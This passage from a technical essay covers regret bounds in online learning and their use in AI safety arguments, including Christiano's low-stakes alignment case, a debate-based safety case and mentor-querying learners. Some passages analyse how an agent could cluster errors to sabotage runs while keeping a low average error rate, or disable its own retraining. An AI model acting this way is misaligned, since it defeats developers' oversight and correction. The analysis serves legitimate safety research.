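A longer context also doesn't correct a prior that leaves out the true source, as in the test with shuffled labels. The prior is part of the weights, so correcting it requires changing them. *Test-time training* does this while the model is in use. A simple version takes an SGD step to lower the log loss on each new piece of text.

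The model can then drop the text and keep part of its information in the weights, so memory use doesn't grow with the length of the stream. Asawa and colleagues cite several methods of this kind, including end-to-end test-time training and sparse memory fine-tuning, but tested none on their benchmark.

Updating the weights also brings back SGD's forgetting and its dependence on the order of the data. Zinkevich's regret bound can apply if the training loss is convex in the updated parameters, but it doesn't guarantee that the model retains what it learned earlier in the stream. A model could keep recent text in its context and move older material into its weights, but each update would need replay or another safeguard against forgetting.

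## A safety argument that relies on a regret bound

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the idea of a regret bound to argue that one part of making AI safe may be manageable. He considers situations where any small number of an AI system's decisions has little effect. If developers keep retraining the system on the situations it meets, it may behave badly for a while after conditions change, but it adapts before it can do much harm. The main remaining problem is finding a training objective that rewards the right behaviour. That problem is still serious, because under a bad objective many small changes can add up to a disaster.

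### From lost utility to regret

Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y in round t and an *aligned* model, one that acts as its developers intend, makes every later decision. In Christiano's argument, the stakes ρ are the largest difference a single output can make to U_t. The delay k is the number of rounds that retraining takes, so the system that decides in round t + k has trained on all data up to round t. The goal is to stay within O(ρk√T) of the utility that an aligned model would achieve over T rounds, where O(·) means "up to a constant factor".

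Write y_t for the system's output and y*_t for the aligned model's. Then U_t(y_t) equals U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) in expectation, because both describe the same course of events: the system decides up to round t and the aligned model decides from round t + 1. When we add up the shortfalls of all rounds, the terms in the middle therefore cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\big]\;=\;U_1(y^*_1)-U_T(y_T)$$

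The right side is the total utility lost by using this system instead of an aligned one. The left side is regret against the aligned model, with −U_t as the loss. If the losses are convex and the comparator is fixed, gradient descent keeps this regret to at most order √T, by the earlier proof.

Suppose a decision can cost at most $100, the delay is 10 decisions and the constant factor is 1. After a million decisions, the bound is 100 × 10 × 1,000, or $1 million, which is $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, the bound is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision.

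The bound improves on the trivial limit of ρT only when T exceeds k², which for a system that makes 10,000 decisions between updates means more than 100 million decisions. For convex losses, a better approach is to run k copies of the learner that take turns, so that each copy has its feedback before its next decision. Their combined regret grows as ρ√(kT).

The argument also assumes that the developers can compute U_t exactly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) allows for an imperfect objective, under which even a well-trained system errs in a fraction ε′ of cases. The bound is then O(ρk√T + ρε′T). If ε′ is 0.001 in the example above, the second term equals the first at 100 million decisions, and the bound per decision can't fall below 10 cents however long the system runs.

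### Why the bound might hold for networks

A neural network's losses aren't convex, but Christiano expects a similar bound to hold, for two reasons. First, SGD's failure to find the best parameters limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so SGD should be compared with the best *learnable* model rather than the best possible one. Second, any satisfactory plan for alignment already has to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. If the aligned model isn't much harder to find, SGD should be able to do about as well as that model.

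The first reason supports a claim about competition more than one about harm. If poor optimisation affects all systems equally, aligned systems don't fall behind, but a system that adapts slowly still makes harmful mistakes in the meantime.

The argument also depends on what "learnable" means. If it means whatever SGD finds on this particular stream, regret is low almost by definition. If it means what a fresh network could learn from the same data, the claim of low regret is substantive, but the warm-start experiments described earlier are evidence against it. *Continuous-time Online Learning via Mean-Field Neural Networks* (2026) defines a comparator of the second kind for very wide networks, the state that noisy gradient descent would reach if the data stopped changing and training continued for a long time.

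Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, makes a related claim in the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. She believes that deep reinforcement learning already has vanishing regret on average over some natural prior, though nobody can yet describe that prior. The claim is hard to test because almost any learner does well under a prior that favours the environments that suit it, so "natural" has to be defined in a way that excludes such priors.

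Another difficulty is that Christiano's aligned comparator improves as the system does, so the regret is dynamic. He suggests instead comparing the system with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training. The comparator is then fixed, but if the world changes too much, no single network will suit the whole stream.

In 2021, Christiano wrote that all the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with low regret, and that he was prepared to revise his view if evidence suggested otherwise.

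### What forgetting and loss of plasticity would do

How forgetting affects the bound depends on whether old situations return and whether relearning gets easier, as with the alternating tasks described earlier. *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent* (2023) reports that SGD typically keeps relearning the same useful features.

Suppose conditions shift every 10,000 decisions, and the first shift causes five bad decisions at $100 each. The table compares three ways in which this cost might develop with the bound from the example above:

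| Bad decisions at the j-th shift | Total cost after 1 million decisions | Total cost after 100 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5/√j (relearning gets easier) | $9,300 | $99,000 |
| 5 (relearning stays equally hard) | $50,000 | $5 million |
| 5 + 0.02(j − 1) (plasticity declines) | $60,000 | $105 million |
| Bound of ρk√T | $1 million | $10 million |

If relearning gets easier at this rate, forgetting only increases the constant factor in the bound. If it stays equally hard, the cost grows in proportion to T and exceeds the bound after 400 million decisions. The average loss still stays at 5 cents per decision, which may be acceptable.

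Loss of plasticity damages Christiano's argument more seriously because the argument relies on the system's ability to adapt. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) describes the limiting case, in which an agent that stops learning keeps incurring error for as long as its environment appears to change.

The experiments by Dohare and colleagues are therefore the kind of evidence that should change Christiano's view. They refute the claim for standard training on long series of abrupt changes. They are weaker evidence about large language models, where the measured decline was small and began late.

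Developers can also work around the problem. *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset* (2024) notes that resetting parameters partly restores plasticity, but that a reset can be too aggressive when the new data resemble the old. Retraining from scratch on all stored data avoids both forgetting and declining plasticity, but it takes longer and so increases the delay, k. Christiano's bound then still holds where it would otherwise have failed, but it is larger. If the delay rises from 10 decisions to 1,000, the bound becomes a hundred times larger.

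To find out which row of the table applies, developers would have to track how well the network performs after each successive shift. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) uses a measure of this kind, the average accuracy during training on each task. If the tasks are equally difficult, a decline in this accuracy from one task to the next indicates loss of plasticity.

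### Errors that retraining can't correct

Regret of order √T allows about 1,000 of the worst possible mistakes in a million decisions. If one such mistake could destroy everything at stake, ρ is as large as the total stakes and the bound is useless. Retraining afterwards doesn't help if the damage is permanent or if the system has disabled the retraining.

A predictor can also have a low total loss and still fail on the decisions that matter most. *Online guarantees and AI control* describes a predictor that does as well as a human overall but is much better at predicting trivial details. Suppose its loss is 0.1 nats lower than the human's on each of a million trivial items, or 100,000 nats in all. Giving the truth a probability of only 0.001 adds 6.9 nats of loss, so the predictor could get more than 14,000 important predictions this badly wrong and still match the human's total.

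One remedy is to add a stronger comparator, a human who can consult the predictor but relies on their own judgement for important decisions. The predictor would have high regret against this comparator. The essay calls the approach unsatisfying. Measuring loss in utility, as Christiano does, also helps because important decisions then count for more.

Buhl and colleagues try to design a setting where the stakes are low. In their proposal, an AI agent does research in a datacentre with no outside connection, which the developers reset after each run. Training continues during deployment and uses debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a simulated human judge decides who wins. They assume that sabotaging a research paper would take several bad actions, so a low error rate would prevent it.

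Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 percent and sabotage takes ten errors in the same run. If errors were independent, about one run in ten million would contain ten or more. But an agent that made exactly ten errors in a random tenth of its runs, and none in the others, would have the same error rate and could sabotage 10 percent of its runs. The agent wouldn't need to coordinate between runs, so resetting the datacentre wouldn't prevent this. The safety argument therefore needs a limit on how errors cluster as well as a bound on the average error rate.

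Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument isn't strong with current techniques and that two of its four main claims fail when the stakes are high.

Exploration is another danger. After a prediction, a learner can work out how every other predictor would have done, but after an action it often sees only the result of that action. Most algorithms with regret guarantees therefore try everything. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no learner can tell which is which before committing to one.

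Some definitions of regret hide this failure because they compare the learner's choices only with the other options in the situations it reaches. After it takes the wrong action, all its options are equally bad, so its later choices count as optimal.

### Learners that ask for help

A learner can avoid some of these experiments by asking someone who already knows what is safe. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a Bayesian learner that imitates a human demonstrator in a world that never resets. The learner keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and selects those with enough weight relative to the models ranked above them. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any selected model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to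 act.

For example, if one top model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

The guarantees require the true demonstrator to be in the model class, with some prior weight w. If α is the threshold for the top set, the true model then stays in that set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with higher probability than the demonstrator would. Requests for help also become rarer over time. If the world responds to an action the same way whoever takes it, events that the demonstrator would never cause can't happen, and sufficiently unlikely ones stay unlikely.

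"Sufficiently" is a severe restriction. Asking for help can raise an action's overall probability by a factor of up to one plus the probability of asking, and these factors multiply over time. Even with two actions and the most favourable constants, the bound over 1,000 steps is informative only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

The imitator did much better in a simulation, where it recommended restaurants to three demanding clients. It had about half a million models and asked for help about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps. No client left in any of 20 runs.

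In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not use a posterior. Each round's payoff is the probability of getting through that round without catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. The product can be low even when the average payoff is high. For example, a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds gives only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The learner never sees the payoffs, but it can ask a mentor what to do.

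They first prove that asking the mentor for help isn't enough in general. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 intervals, each with its own safe action. Each wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000. Over a million rounds, a learner that guesses has about a four in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor always avoids it. A learner that asks about only a small share of the intervals does little better than one that guesses.

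The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, and that an action the mentor recommends for one input is almost as safe for similar inputs. The learner chooses a policy with a version of exponential weights, but asks for help if the current input is too far from every earlier one where the mentor recommended the action that policy would take. As the number of rounds grows, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the learner's goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help.

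The convergence is slow if the inputs have many dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions in T rounds grows as

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

for n dimensions. Over a million rounds, that is 10 percent of rounds for n = 1 and 72 percent for n = 10.

This result covers only avoiding catastrophe. The later paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends it to earning reward when actions have permanent effects. Its regret measure compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a learner's later choices don't count as optimal if it ruined its prospects early. Regret and the number of questions both still grow more slowly than T.

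Cohen and colleagues' guarantees rely on an exact posterior. So does an earlier method of Kosoy's, in which an AI system hands control to a human who avoids irreversible mistakes and sometimes acts optimally. An approximate posterior could fail without warning. If it drops the correct model of the demonstrator and the remaining models agree, the learner stops asking for help even though it still needs it.

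Plaut and colleagues avoid this dependence, but their algorithm still has the computational problem of a finite mixture, because it keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the class. With one-dimensional inputs, a million rounds and a class of complexity 10 (measured by its *VC dimension*), their bound on the number of these policies is about 10⁵⁶. They leave open whether a faster algorithm exists.
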